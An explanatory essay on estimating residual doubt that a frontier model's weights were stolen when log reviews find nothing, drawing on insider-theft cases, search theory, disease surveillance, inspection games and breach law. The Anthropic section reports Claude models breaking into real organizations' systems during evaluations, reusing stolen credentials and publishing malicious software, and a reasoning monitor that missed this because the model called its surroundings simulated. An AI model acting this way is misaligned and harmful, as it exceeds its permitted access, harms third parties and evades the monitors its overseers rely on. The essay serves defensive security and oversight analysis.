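The most useful baseline is probably the job schedule. Almost every load of a frontier model has a purpose that someone could have written down beforehand, so someone should ask about any load without an approved job. A thief can get around this by submitting a job with a plausible name, so someone also has to check what the approved jobs do.

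### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied confidential files from Google for almost a year before anyone there noticed. He took trade secrets about chips and data centers, not model weights, but he had permission to read the files, as would many people who stole weights.

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job authorized him to read confidential information about the hardware, the software, and the AI models they supported. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he allegedly uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account, an average of about three a day. Before uploading them, he allegedly copied their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing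 in California Arrested for Theft* describes this as a way of evading Google's data loss prevention systems, which monitor data leaving the network.

Google was logging employees' file transfers throughout this period, but the first upload it noticed was a later one, which Ding made from China to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. When an investigator asked him about it, he said he wanted evidence of his work. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and he didn't mention the earlier ones.

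Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. This gave Google a reason to search its full records of his network activity, and it found the earlier uploads 19 months after they began and almost eight months after they stopped.

According to the indictment, that search came only after the news from Beijing, almost four weeks after the upload. A reviewer who finds one suspicious entry should search everything else the account did, even if its owner has a good explanation. The reviewer should also check that explanation against evidence the owner doesn't control. On 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, creating false entries that looked ordinary. Investigators found this out from camera footage.

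In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes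 that Ding is appealing.

The case is weaker evidence about how easily someone could steal weights. Prosecutors told the jury about some two thousand pages of documents, which take up almost no space compared with a two-terabyte model. Atlas is also too large to paste into a note-taking program. An egress limit that Ding's PDFs would never trigger might well stop a thief with 128 large files.

The case may also be too reassuring. Google looked into Ding's history because he had advertised his startup to a room full of investors. If he had kept quiet, the uploads might still be unnoticed in the log. We can't take 19 months as the usual time that such a theft goes unnoticed, because the cases nobody has found would raise the average.

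### Valid credentials at LastPass

An intruder with a stolen password creates the same difficulty, even if every employee is loyal. On 25 August 2022 LastPass, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, announced that an intruder had used a developer's account to take some of its source code, and that it had seen no evidence of access to customer data or vaults. In September, after an investigation, it reported no evidence that the intruder had been active outside a four-day period in August.

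In December LastPass disclosed that an intruder had used information from the August theft to get into its cloud storage and copy customer data, including a backup of the vaults. In a fuller account in early 2023, LastPass said this second campaign ran from 12 August to 26 October, so it was under way when the company made both of its earlier statements. The intruder had broken into the home computer of a senior engineer, one of four people with access to the necessary decryption keys, and stolen his credentials. LastPass had logging and alerts switched on, but because the credentials were valid, its investigators at first struggled to tell the intruder's activity from legitimate work.

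LastPass said twice that it had no evidence, and both statements may have been true. A customer who concluded from them that the vaults were safe would have been relying on the fourth premise, which turned out to be false.

Staff can easily check for stolen credentials by sending each person a list of the reads logged under their account and asking, "Was this you?" This works best when few people have access. An honest engineer who was asleep at the time will say no. The check doesn't catch someone like Ding, who would say yes. People also forget what they did weeks ago, so staff should ask soon after the reads. If the account belongs to a program, there is nobody to ask, and the reviewer has to go back to the job schedule.

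### Anthropic's search for incidents that nobody had noticed

A 2026 review by Anthropic shows how much a search can reveal when no alert has fired. Anthropic searched transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run, for break-ins by its own Claude models, not for stolen weights.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to the systems of real organizations. The instructions for these tests told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

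The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Until the review, Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment didn't know that the connection was open, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped find the problem sooner. The two affected organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. In one incident, Claude took a security company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems, so the log entries there presumably named a legitimate account.

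On 22 July, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that no alert had fired, but that report would have been almost no evidence that its models had stayed inside their tests.

The July search was far better, but it also missed an incident. Anthropic explained in September that the AI agent it had relied on to search the transcripts had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside research group, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The fifth premise failed here because the January transcript, however suspicious it looked, wasn't among those that Anthropic searched.

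Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents, which staff already knew about, and no others as severe or worse. The four incidents were therefore not new discoveries from the wider search.

That empty result is substantial evidence because Anthropic has described what it searched and how, but it has limits. Claude reviewed about 1.9 percent of the transcripts, so it would not have seen an incident that showed none of the first stage's signs. Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible but small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this search knew what the four looked like.

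Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents as they happened. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behavior reliably. Another type, an AI system that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

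### What to write down about a search

A reviewer who reports an empty result should record enough for somebody else to repeat the search. For Atlas, suppose the developer's software gives every load a suspicion score from 0 to 100, adding points for an unscheduled job, an unfamiliar machine or an unusual hour. The (invented) record for March might look like this:

| Item | What the reviewer recorded |
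|---|---|
| Query | All loads with a score above 70, a threshold set on 1 March |
| Share of entries read | Software scored all 312 loads; people read the entries for 16 of them, about 5 percent |
| Baseline | The job schedule, and each account's loads from December to February |
| Who judged | Software chose the 16 loads; two security engineers judged them |
| How they cleared the loads | 15 from job records, one on the account owner's word |

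The date the threshold was set matters because a reviewer can get an empty result from any log by setting the threshold high enough. If 16 loads score above 70 and none scores above 95, a reviewer who raises the threshold to 95 after seeing the scores can report that nothing exceeded it.

The engineers read the 16 loads with the highest scores, not a random 5 percent of all loads, so they had no chance of seeing a theft that scored 60. Reading some low-scoring loads as well helps, but it is unlikely to turn up a single theft. If the engineers pick 30 of the other 296 loads at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of including the theft. Such a sample is mainly useful for finding out whether some common kind of odd behavior gets low scores.

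A later reader can use the baseline's dates to work out which thefts it could hide. If somebody started copying Atlas in December, the March loads would look normal for that account. A reviewer who suspects this can repeat the search with an older baseline and see whether the scores change.

If an AI system judged any of the entries, the record should include the model's name and instructions. AI judges are becoming common in this work, and METR relied on AI tools when it examined the OpenAI incident. After Anthropic's experience with the monitor, it would also be sensible to run the judge both with and without the job descriptions. If a load looks innocent only with a description such as "quarterly safety test", a person should check that the test took place.

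As the last row shows, the empty result depends on trust. Job records support fifteen of the sixteen decisions, but the other rests on the account owner's word, the same kind of evidence Google's investigator had on 8 December.

### Missed thefts and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more thefts but also flags more ordinary work. Suppose Atlas's staff measure this by staging 20 thefts with valid accounts and counting how many score above each of three thresholds. They then count how many of the 312 ordinary loads in March score above each threshold, and allow two hours to check each of those.

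| Threshold | Staged thefts flagged | Ordinary loads flagged | Hours of checking | Chance that at least one ordinary load stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 of 20 | 3 | 6 | 6% |
| 70 | 14 of 20 | 16 | 32 | 28% |
| 40 | 18 of 20 | 94 | 188 | 85% |

The last column assumes that staff can't explain one flagged load in 50, perhaps because the engineer has left and kept no notes. With 16 flagged loads, the chance that at least one stays unexplained is

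$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 0.28.$$

This is *f* in the Bayes calculation, the chance of an uncleared false alarm.

At a threshold of 90, the search is quick and usually comes back empty, but it misses 12 of the 20 staged thefts. At 40, it misses only two, but checking the flagged loads takes one person more than a month. In 85 percent of months without a theft, a reviewer still could not honestly report an empty result.

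A developer that wants a clean report is then tempted to raise the threshold or accept weaker explanations. The weaker explanations are harder for an outsider to notice, because the query in the report stays the same.

Mistakes in checking can also cancel the benefit of the lower threshold. Suppose that engineers with 16 loads to check wrongly clear one in ten of the flagged thefts. The search at 70 then catches 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of all thefts. If the same engineers have 94 loads to check, hurry, and wrongly clear four in ten, the search at 40 catches only 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, even though it flags more thefts.

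Engineers are likely to hurry because almost every flagged load is innocent. With a 2 percent chance of a theft in March and a threshold of 70, about one flagged load in 1,100 would be a theft. An engineer could check flagged loads for years and never see a theft. Staff can counter this by adding staged thefts to the flagged loads without telling the engineers, and counting how many the engineers clear.

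None of the three thresholds catches an engineer who steals the weights by adding a line to a scheduled test, because the theft adds no log entries to score. If a quarter of thieves work this way, the search at 70 catches 47 percent of thefts instead of 63. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, but requiring a second person to approve every change to a test's code would, because the thief would have to get the extra line past a colleague.

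## Calculating the doubt that remains

For Atlas, all five premises hold only in part, and how well they hold depends on the path. The storage service logs nearly every read, but reads of a partner's copy don't appear in the developer's log, and some paths aren't on the developer's list. The reviewer therefore has to work through the paths one at a time to estimate *c*, the chance that the review would have caught a theft.

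Each path *i* needs two numbers. One is its share of likely thefts, $w_i$, meaning the chance that a thief would have used this path if there was a theft. The shares add up to 1. The other is $d_i$, the chance that the review would catch a theft on that path:

$$d_i = \text{share logged} \times \text{uptime} \times \text{chance of recognition}.$$

The share logged is the proportion of reads on the path that create an entry. Uptime is the chance that logging was running at the time and that the entry survived. The chance of recognition covers the last two premises, since the search has to include the entry and somebody has to see that it is suspicious. The chance that the review misses a theft is then

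$$\sum_i w_i(1-d_i).$$

*Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024), which studies where to place detectors, counts undetected attacks in the same way. For each possible target, it takes the chance that an attacker chooses that target and the detectors miss the attack, then adds these chances together.

Here are some invented figures for Atlas, assuming a somewhat better search than the one in the March example:

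| Path | Share of likely thefts (*w*) | Share logged | Uptime | Chance of recognition | *d* | *w*(1 − *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main storage | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.0864 |
| Serving machines | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.294 | 0.1765 |
| Partners' copies | 0.15 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0.1500 |
| Backups | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.0755 |
| Unknown paths | 0.10 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0.1000 |
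| Total | 1.00 | | | | | 0.5884 |

The review would miss about 59 percent of thefts. This figure replaces 1 − *c* in the formula for a single log. With no false alarms, a review that finds nothing lowers a 2 percent prior only to about 1.2 percent. Among 10,000 such developers, 200 of whom had their weights stolen, the reviews would find 82 thefts and miss 118.

Improving the storage log further would help little. If the review caught every theft from main storage, the miss chance would fall by 0.0864, to about 0.50, and the residual doubt would fall to about 1.0 percent. If it also caught every theft from the serving machines and the backups, a quarter of thefts would still go through partners' copies or unknown paths, leaving a residual doubt of about 0.5 percent. With these shares, the doubt can't go lower until the developer gets evidence about those two kinds of theft.

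### Searching for a lost aircraft

People who search for sunken ships and aircraft use the same calculation. They divide the area into cells and estimate, for each cell, the probability that the wreck is there and the probability that a search would find it if it were.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. French investigators searched for the wreck without success in 2009 and 2010. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how its authors helped to find it. The aircraft had to be within 40 nautical miles of its last known position, so the team sampled 75,000 possible positions for the wreck inside that circle. They multiplied the probability of each position by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This shifted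 probability away from places that ships had searched well and towards the rest of the circle. In April 2011, searchers using the resulting map found the wreckage after a week.

A reviewer can do this with the paths to Atlas by dividing each figure in the last column of the table by the total:

| Path | Share of likely thefts before the search | Share after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Main storage | 40% | 15% |
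| Serving machines | 25% | 30% |
| Partners' copies | 15% | 25% |
| Backups | 10% | 13% |
| Unknown paths | 10% | 17% |

If there was a theft, the thief probably didn't go through main storage, although that was the most likely path before anyone read the storage log. A reviewer with another week should therefore spend it checking the serving machines or getting logs from the partners, rather than rereading the storage log.

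### When two safeguards fail together

The search for Flight 447 also shows how this method can go wrong. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders had a beacon that should have sent out sound underwater. Ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues had to decide how much this silence lowered the probability that the wreck was where the ships had listened.

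They estimated that each beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or broke independently of each other, the chance of hearing at least one was

$$(1-0.1^2)(0.8)^2 + 0.9\,(2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2) \approx 0.92.$$

But if the beacons were so close together that a crash would destroy both or neither, the second did not improve the chance that one would survive, and the figure was only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The team thought this case more likely and settled on 0.77, so it cut the probability of every position in range of the ships by about three quarters before rescaling.

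The wreck was in an area that the ships had searched thoroughly. When investigators recovered one of the recorders and connected its beacon to a charged battery, the beacon made no sound. The crash had probably broken both beacons. The team had already doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map that assumed neither worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. Stone and colleagues now say it would have been better to treat the condition of the beacons as another unknown, alongside the position of the wreck.

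Logs can also fail together. The Microsoft bug of September 2024 damaged the records of several products at once because the same kind of agent uploaded them. At Atlas's developer, one program might collect both the storage log and the egress log, or one administrator might be able to switch off both.

For a thief who leaves traces on only one path, a shared cause doesn't change the average miss chance, as long as each *d* already allows for it. It matters much more when a reviewer counts on two logs to catch the same theft. Suppose the storage log and the egress log each have an 80 percent chance of exposing it. If they fail independently, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the time. Now suppose that both depend on a collector that works 90 percent of the time, and that each log exposes 89 percent of thefts when it does. Each log still catches 80 percent overall, but the chance that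 both miss is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times (0.11)^2 \approx 0.11,$$

nearly three times as high.

A reviewer can't list every shared cause, but can assign a probability to an unknown one. Aircraft and ships searched for floating debris from Flight 447 for almost six days before finding any. Stone and colleagues thought a working search was so unlikely to take that long that they assigned a 70 percent chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. If the reviewer of Atlas's logs assigns a 30 percent chance that the checks were ineffective for an unknown reason, the chance of missing a theft rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.59, or about 0.71, and the residual doubt rises to 1.4 percent.

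### Showing that a country is free of a disease

Veterinary authorities often have to argue from tests that found nothing. A country that wants to restrict imports may have to show that it doesn't have a disease, and it can't test every animal. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced the usual way to estimate how strongly negative tests support that claim. Analysts assume that the disease is present and draw a tree of what could happen next. The branches might divide animals by species, then by whether they are infected, whether anyone takes a sample, and whether the laboratory identifies the disease. *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System*, which applies the method to tuberculosis in cattle, describes the arithmetic. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each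 route through the tree, then add the results for the routes that end in detection. The table for Atlas is a small tree of this kind.

*Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) used such trees for the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can cause a fatal disease in people. It combined ten years of Swedish tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boars and rodents, all of which were negative. Starting from a prior of 50 percent, it calculated a 99 percent probability that Sweden was free of the parasite at the end of 2009, with an interval of 97 to 99.5 percent.

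The paper came out on 11 February 2011, the same month Sweden first found the parasite. *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* reports that authorities then tested 2,985 more foxes and found the parasite established in three regions, though only about 0.1 percent of foxes carried it.

The calculation had assumed that if the parasite was in Sweden, 1 percent of foxes would carry it. Analysts call this assumed figure the design prevalence, and it has a large effect. Suppose a country tests 300 foxes, about as many as Sweden did in a typical year, with a test that detects 80 percent of infections. If 1 percent of foxes carry the parasite, the chance of finding at least one is

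$$1-(1-0.8 \times 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.91.$$

If 0.1 percent carry it, the chance is only 0.21.

Wahlström and colleagues had tested this assumption. With a design prevalence of 0.5 percent in foxes, Sweden's probability of freedom fell to 95 percent, and with 0.05 percent it fell to 54 percent. So the paper did contain a warning, but not in the headline figure. The interval of 97 to 99.5 percent didn't include it either, because the model varied the quality of the tests and kept the design prevalence fixed. (The parasite may also have arrived after 2009, though its presence in three regions makes a very recent arrival less likely.)

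The same problem arises for Atlas if a review assumes a theft of all 128 files. Suppose the search recognises a full copy from main storage 80 percent of the time, but recognises a theft of only 32 files, a quarter of the model, 30 percent of the time. The remaining doubt about a full copy is then a poor guide to the doubt about the smaller theft. The reviewer should decide on the smallest theft that matters and calculate the doubt for that one.

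The EU still requires countries that claim to be free of the parasite to run surveys that would detect it at 1 percent prevalence with 95 percent confidence (Rusinà and Zancanaro, 2026, *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*). Finland, Ireland, Norway and the United Kingdom (for Northern Ireland) all met this standard and found no infected animals. A survey that only just met it would have about a 26 percent chance of detecting the parasite if it were as rare as it was in Sweden in 2011.

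Testing many animals doesn't help much if the testers don't know what to look for. In 2009, people in Sweden inspected the meat of 47,310 wild boars. Wahlström and colleagues estimated that these inspections had about a 3 percent chance of finding the parasite, because the inspectors were mostly laymen who were unlikely to recognise it. With the skill expected of trained inspectors, the chance would have been over 80 percent. Similarly, if a developer reports searching 40,000 log entries, we need to know who searched them and what they were looking for.

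The foxes are a poor comparison in one way. Once the tapeworm is established in a country, it stays there, so each year's survey gives another chance to find it, and several years of negative results strengthen the evidence that it is absent. A theft leaves log entries only when it happens, so an April log that also shows nothing suspicious is no evidence about whether somebody took the weights in March.

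The doubt about Atlas therefore grows with time. Suppose the prior is 2 percent every month, the months are independent, and each review brings it down to 1.2 percent. After twelve empty results, the probability that somebody has stolen the weights at some point in the year is

$$1-(1-0.0119)^{12} \approx 0.13.$$

Without any reviews, the probability of a theft at some point would be about 22 percent. A theft at some point is about eleven times as probable after a full year without a suspicious entry as after one clean month, although a developer might expect the full year to sound better.

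### A thief who chooses the path

Unlike a sunken aircraft, which can't move to avoid a search, a thief can find out which paths the developer logs and use one that isn't logged.

Suppose the thief knows that partners' copies of Atlas create no entries in the developer's log. The share of likely thefts for that path is then 1 instead of 0.15, and the shares for all the other paths are 0. The review is certain to miss the theft, and an empty result leaves the prior at 2 percent. Improvements elsewhere make no difference:

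| Situation | Residual doubt if thieves ignore the logging | Residual doubt if the thief uses an unlogged path |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 1.2% | 2% |
| Review catches every theft from main storage | 1.0% | 2% |
| Review catches every theft except through partners' copies and unknown paths | 0.5% | 2% |
| Original review, plus a second check that catches half of what it misses on every path | 0.6% | 1.0% |

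The second check in the last row could combine egress meters with custody records, at both the developer and its partners. It is far from perfect, but it works on the paths where the log doesn't, so it is the only one of these changes that helps against an informed thief.

Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes such a game as a model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, who may have a reason to break the rules, is following them. It distinguishes these games from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where nobody is trying to avoid detection. In an inspection game, the analyst has to assume that a violation "is executed strategically".

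Take a reviewer who has time to search only one log properly each month. Searching the storage log catches 80 percent of thefts from storage, and searching the serving machines' log catches 40 percent of thefts from those machines. A reviewer who always picks the storage log, because it is the better one, will never catch a thief who knows this. The reviewer does better by choosing at random each month, with a one in three chance of searching the storage log and a two in three chance of searching the other. A thief who copies from storage then faces a detection probability of

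$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 \approx 0.27,$$

and one who copies from the serving machines faces $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.4$, which is the same. Knowing the odds doesn't help the thief. Rather surprisingly, the reviewer should spend more months on the log that is worse at exposing thefts, because otherwise thieves would prefer that path.

The reviewer can even announce these odds, as long as the log chosen each month stays secret. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which studies inspections spread over several periods, finds that inspectors do better when they can publicly commit to a strategy. In its model, the inspector's best plan also doesn't depend on whether someone has already broken the rules unnoticed, which is useful because a reviewer wouldn't know.

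*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the violator also chooses how to break the rules. The inspector first decides how many false alarms to tolerate, then picks the test that, within that limit, does best against the violation it is least likely to detect. For Atlas, this would mean judging a search by the path on which it performs worst, not by its average over all paths.

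*Inspection and crime prevention* also reports how an inspector should divide effort among several parties. If a little effort finds most violations, the inspector should spread it over all of them, but if a superficial inspection finds almost nothing, the inspector should choose one party at random and inspect it thoroughly. This probably applies to logs. A quick look for unapproved accounts is worth doing on every path, but checking what the approved jobs did takes days, and half a check may find nothing.

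Not every thief will know where the gaps are. An outsider with one stolen password may take the first copy of the weights they find. If half of all thieves know of an unlogged path and the other half choose as in the first table, the miss chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.79, and the residual doubt is 1.6 percent. But engineers who work with the weights every day and intruders who have spent weeks inside the network are likely to know of such a path, so the reviewer should use the figure for an informed thief for them.

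### Where the numbers come from

The developer can measure some of the inputs. Reading a harmless test file through different paths shows which ones create log entries. A red team, a group the developer asks to attack it, can stage thefts to measure the chance that a theft is recognized.

If the review recognises 16 of 20 thefts from storage that a red team stages, the best estimate of its detection rate is 80 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. Since some thieves will be harder to catch than the red team, the reviewer might extend the range down to 30 percent.

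The shares of likely thefts are mostly expert judgement, because too few thefts of weights are known to calculate them from past cases. Stone and colleagues had a similar problem when estimating where a crashed aircraft lay, since a crash can't be repeated to measure how often the wreck lands in each place. They combined three accounts of where the wreck might be and, after talking to the French investigators, weighted them 35, 35 and 30 percent. In past searches, detection estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions had tended to be too optimistic, so the team never credited a sensor with more than a 90 percent chance of detection. A developer's staff may be too optimistic about their own logging in the same way, so a reviewer could reasonably set a similar cap on any untested estimate of how well it works.

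Wahlström and colleagues asked for three numbers for each uncertain input instead of one. For the chance that a meat inspector would notice signs of the parasite in a pig, for example, the lowest value was 1 percent, the most likely 10 percent and the highest 20 percent. A computer then picked a value for each input, favouring the likely ones, and calculated the result. It did this 5,000 times, and the spread of the results gave the interval. The method is easy to copy for Atlas. Several people would give their three numbers separately so that they don't influence one another. But as the Swedish result shows, the interval includes only the doubts that somebody has put into the model.

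### Why to give a range

With inputs like these, "1.2 percent" is too precise. A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs, first one at a time and then together, to see how far the answer moves. In this one, when the share of one path changes, the others grow or shrink in proportion:

| Input | Values tried | Residual doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of thefts through unknown paths | 2% to 30% | 1.1% to 1.4% |
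| Share of thefts through partners' copies | 5% to 40% | 1.1% to 1.4% |
| Chance of recognising a theft from storage | 95% to 30% | 1.1% to 1.6% |
| All three together | Most to least favourable | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Prior, with the other inputs unchanged | 0.1% to 20% | 0.06% to 13% |

The prior matters most by far, but readers can supply their own. The reviewer can report the chance that the review would miss a theft, which runs from 0.42 to 0.91 when the other three inputs vary together. Finding nothing therefore cuts the odds of theft by only a little more than half on the most favourable assumptions, and hardly changes them on the least favourable. This review can't rule out a theft anywhere in that range.

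The range also helps the developer decide what to measure next. If the red team staged 100 thefts from storage instead of 20, and the review recognised 80 of them, the confidence interval would shrink to roughly 71 to 87 percent. The residual doubt would then range from 1.1 to 1.3 percent instead of 1.1 to 1.4, a small improvement for 80 more staged thefts. Getting logs from the partners and searching them half as well as the storage log would lower the estimate itself, from 1.2 to about 1.1 percent. It would also leave an informed thief with one fewer unwatched path.

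## What breach law, auditing and nuclear inspection accept as proof of absence

On the figures for Atlas, finding nothing in the logs cuts the odds of theft by 9 to 58 percent. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough to conclude that the weights were not stolen. Health regulators, data protection authorities, auditors and nuclear inspectors face similar decisions when records show no sign of trouble. None of them lets an organization rely on such records alone, but they differ on when it has to prove that nothing went wrong and how much proof is enough.

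### Health records

US hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle records for them follow privacy rules made under HIPAA, a 1996 law. If someone obtains, sees, uses or passes on a patient's information in a way the rules don't permit, the law presumes a breach. The organization can rebut this only by demonstrating a "low probability" of compromise. According to eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, the government's online text of the rule, it must assess at least four factors:

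1. what the information was and how much of it there was, including how easily someone could work out which patients it describes;
2. who used or received it;
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
4. how far the organization has reduced the risk.

Suppose that on 12 March a contractor's account read 40 of Atlas's 128 files without permission. If HIPAA covered model weights, the developer would have to treat the weights as compromised until it showed otherwise.

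The first factor counts against the developer, because 40 files are 31 percent of the model, and RAND thinks 25 percent of some models might be enough to be dangerous. On the second factor, a contractor who opened the wrong folder is less worrying than a stranger with the contractor's password. The storage log settles part of the third, since it shows that the account received the files, but the developer still needs egress records to find out whether they went any further. On the fourth, the developer can lock the account and wipe the contractor's laptop, but this helps only if nobody has made another copy.

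The rule puts no figure on "low probability". Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the files left its network, then checks the egress records and finds no sign of it. If the records would have shown the files leaving nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 4 percent, which a regulator might accept as low. If they would have shown it only three times out of ten, the chance is still 23 percent. The developer can truthfully say in both cases that it has no evidence that the files left, but in the second it hasn't met the burden of proof.

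HIPAA's presumption is less help with the developer's original claim that nobody stole Atlas in March. The presumption applies only once somebody has discovered access that the rules don't permit, and it shifts the burden of proof only on whether that access did damage. A hospital that has found no improper access doesn't have to prove that there was none.

It also excludes a few harmless cases. One is an employee who opens the wrong record in good faith while doing their job. Another is a disclosure to someone who the organization believes in good faith couldn't reasonably have retained the information. This would cover a visitor who glimpsed Atlas's weights on a screen, since nobody can memorize billions of numbers, but not one who had the files on a laptop for an hour.

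### Three ransomware attacks with clean outbound logs

In the EU, an organization that suffers a breach of personal data must notify the authorities, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has published worked examples to help organizations decide. The examples are fictitious but based on typical cases.

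Four of the examples in the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) involve ransomware, in which an attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. In one example, a public transportation company finds that the attacker also copied its data. In the other three, the victim's logs of all data leaving its network show no outward flow during the attack, and the victim concludes, with help from an outside security company, that the attacker only encrypted the data.

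| Victim | Had it encrypted its own data beforehand? | Recovery | Notify the authority? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small manufacturer | Yes, and the attacker didn't get the key | From backup, within hours | No | No |
| Agricultural company | No | Mostly from paper, in five working days | Yes | No |
| Hospital | Not specified | Mostly from backup, in two working days | Yes | Yes |

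The logs are equally clean in all three cases, so they can't be why the answers differ. The agricultural company has to notify because it had no electronic backup, and the hospital because it had to postpone operations and holds sensitive data on thousands of people.

In the agricultural company's case, however, the EDPB warns that sophisticated malware can edit log files to remove its traces. Unless the company sends copies of its logs to a central server, it cannot claim that "the absence of a log entry proves the absence of exfiltration", even after a thorough investigation.

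Suppose, using invented numbers, that unedited logs would reveal nine out of ten thefts and that 40 percent of thieves can edit the logs. The probability of detecting a theft is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If there are no false alarms, finding nothing suspicious lowers the odds of theft to 46 percent of their original value. If the company copies each entry to a server that the thief can't reach, finding nothing lowers the odds to 10 percent of their original value.

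The manufacturer's case is more awkward because its investigators are supposed to have established "with certainty" that no data left. That certainty is harder to accept than the EDPB's own advice that companies in this position consider whether data left without a trace in the logs. The manufacturer's main protection is its encryption, since anyone who did take a copy can't read it, at least until someone finds a way to break the encryption. A developer could make the same argument about an encrypted backup of Atlas if it can show that the thief didn't get the keys.

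When a company is unsure what an intruder did, the EDPB advises it to assess the risk based on the worse scenario. The company shouldn't wait for a detailed forensic examination before deciding whether to notify, because it can send further information later. It must also document every breach, including those it doesn't report. If it decides that a risk is unlikely and turns out to be wrong, the authority can impose sanctions.

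If Atlas's developer followed this advice after finding an intruder on a machine that could read the weights, it would plan for a stolen model while still checking the logs. Like HIPAA's breach rule, though, the advice applies only after somebody has noticed a breach.

### What an auditor may write

Auditors start with a claim, whether or not anyone has noticed an incident. The main international standard for checking claims other than past financial results is ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces it with later amendments.

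An auditor can offer reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with a given law. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity broke the law.

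An auditor can't use the negative wording just because a search found nothing. The work must also raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who has seen nothing wrong but has too little evidence must do more work and, if that isn't practicable, cannot give the normal conclusion. An auditor who notices something suspicious must, even in a limited engagement, keep working until they can decide whether the claim is probably sound or actually wrong. Google's investigator, who accepted Ding's explanation of one upload without searching the earlier ones, would not have met that standard.

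Written assurances from the developer aren't enough either. Auditors must ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of, but this confirmation can't replace other evidence the auditor could reasonably expect to get. If management refuses, the missing confirmation does count as evidence, because the auditor asked for it and knows that management could have supplied it.

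### When the auditor can't see everything

Suppose a reviewer of Atlas asks for the partners' logs and doesn't get them. Auditors call this a scope limitation if it leaves them without enough evidence. The evidence is still missing even if the reason is innocent, for example if a partner accidentally destroyed its logs, or if the event the auditor needed to observe happened before the auditor arrived.

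The auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence, such as the partners' egress records and a count of their drives. If that works, there is no scope limitation. Otherwise the auditor has three options:

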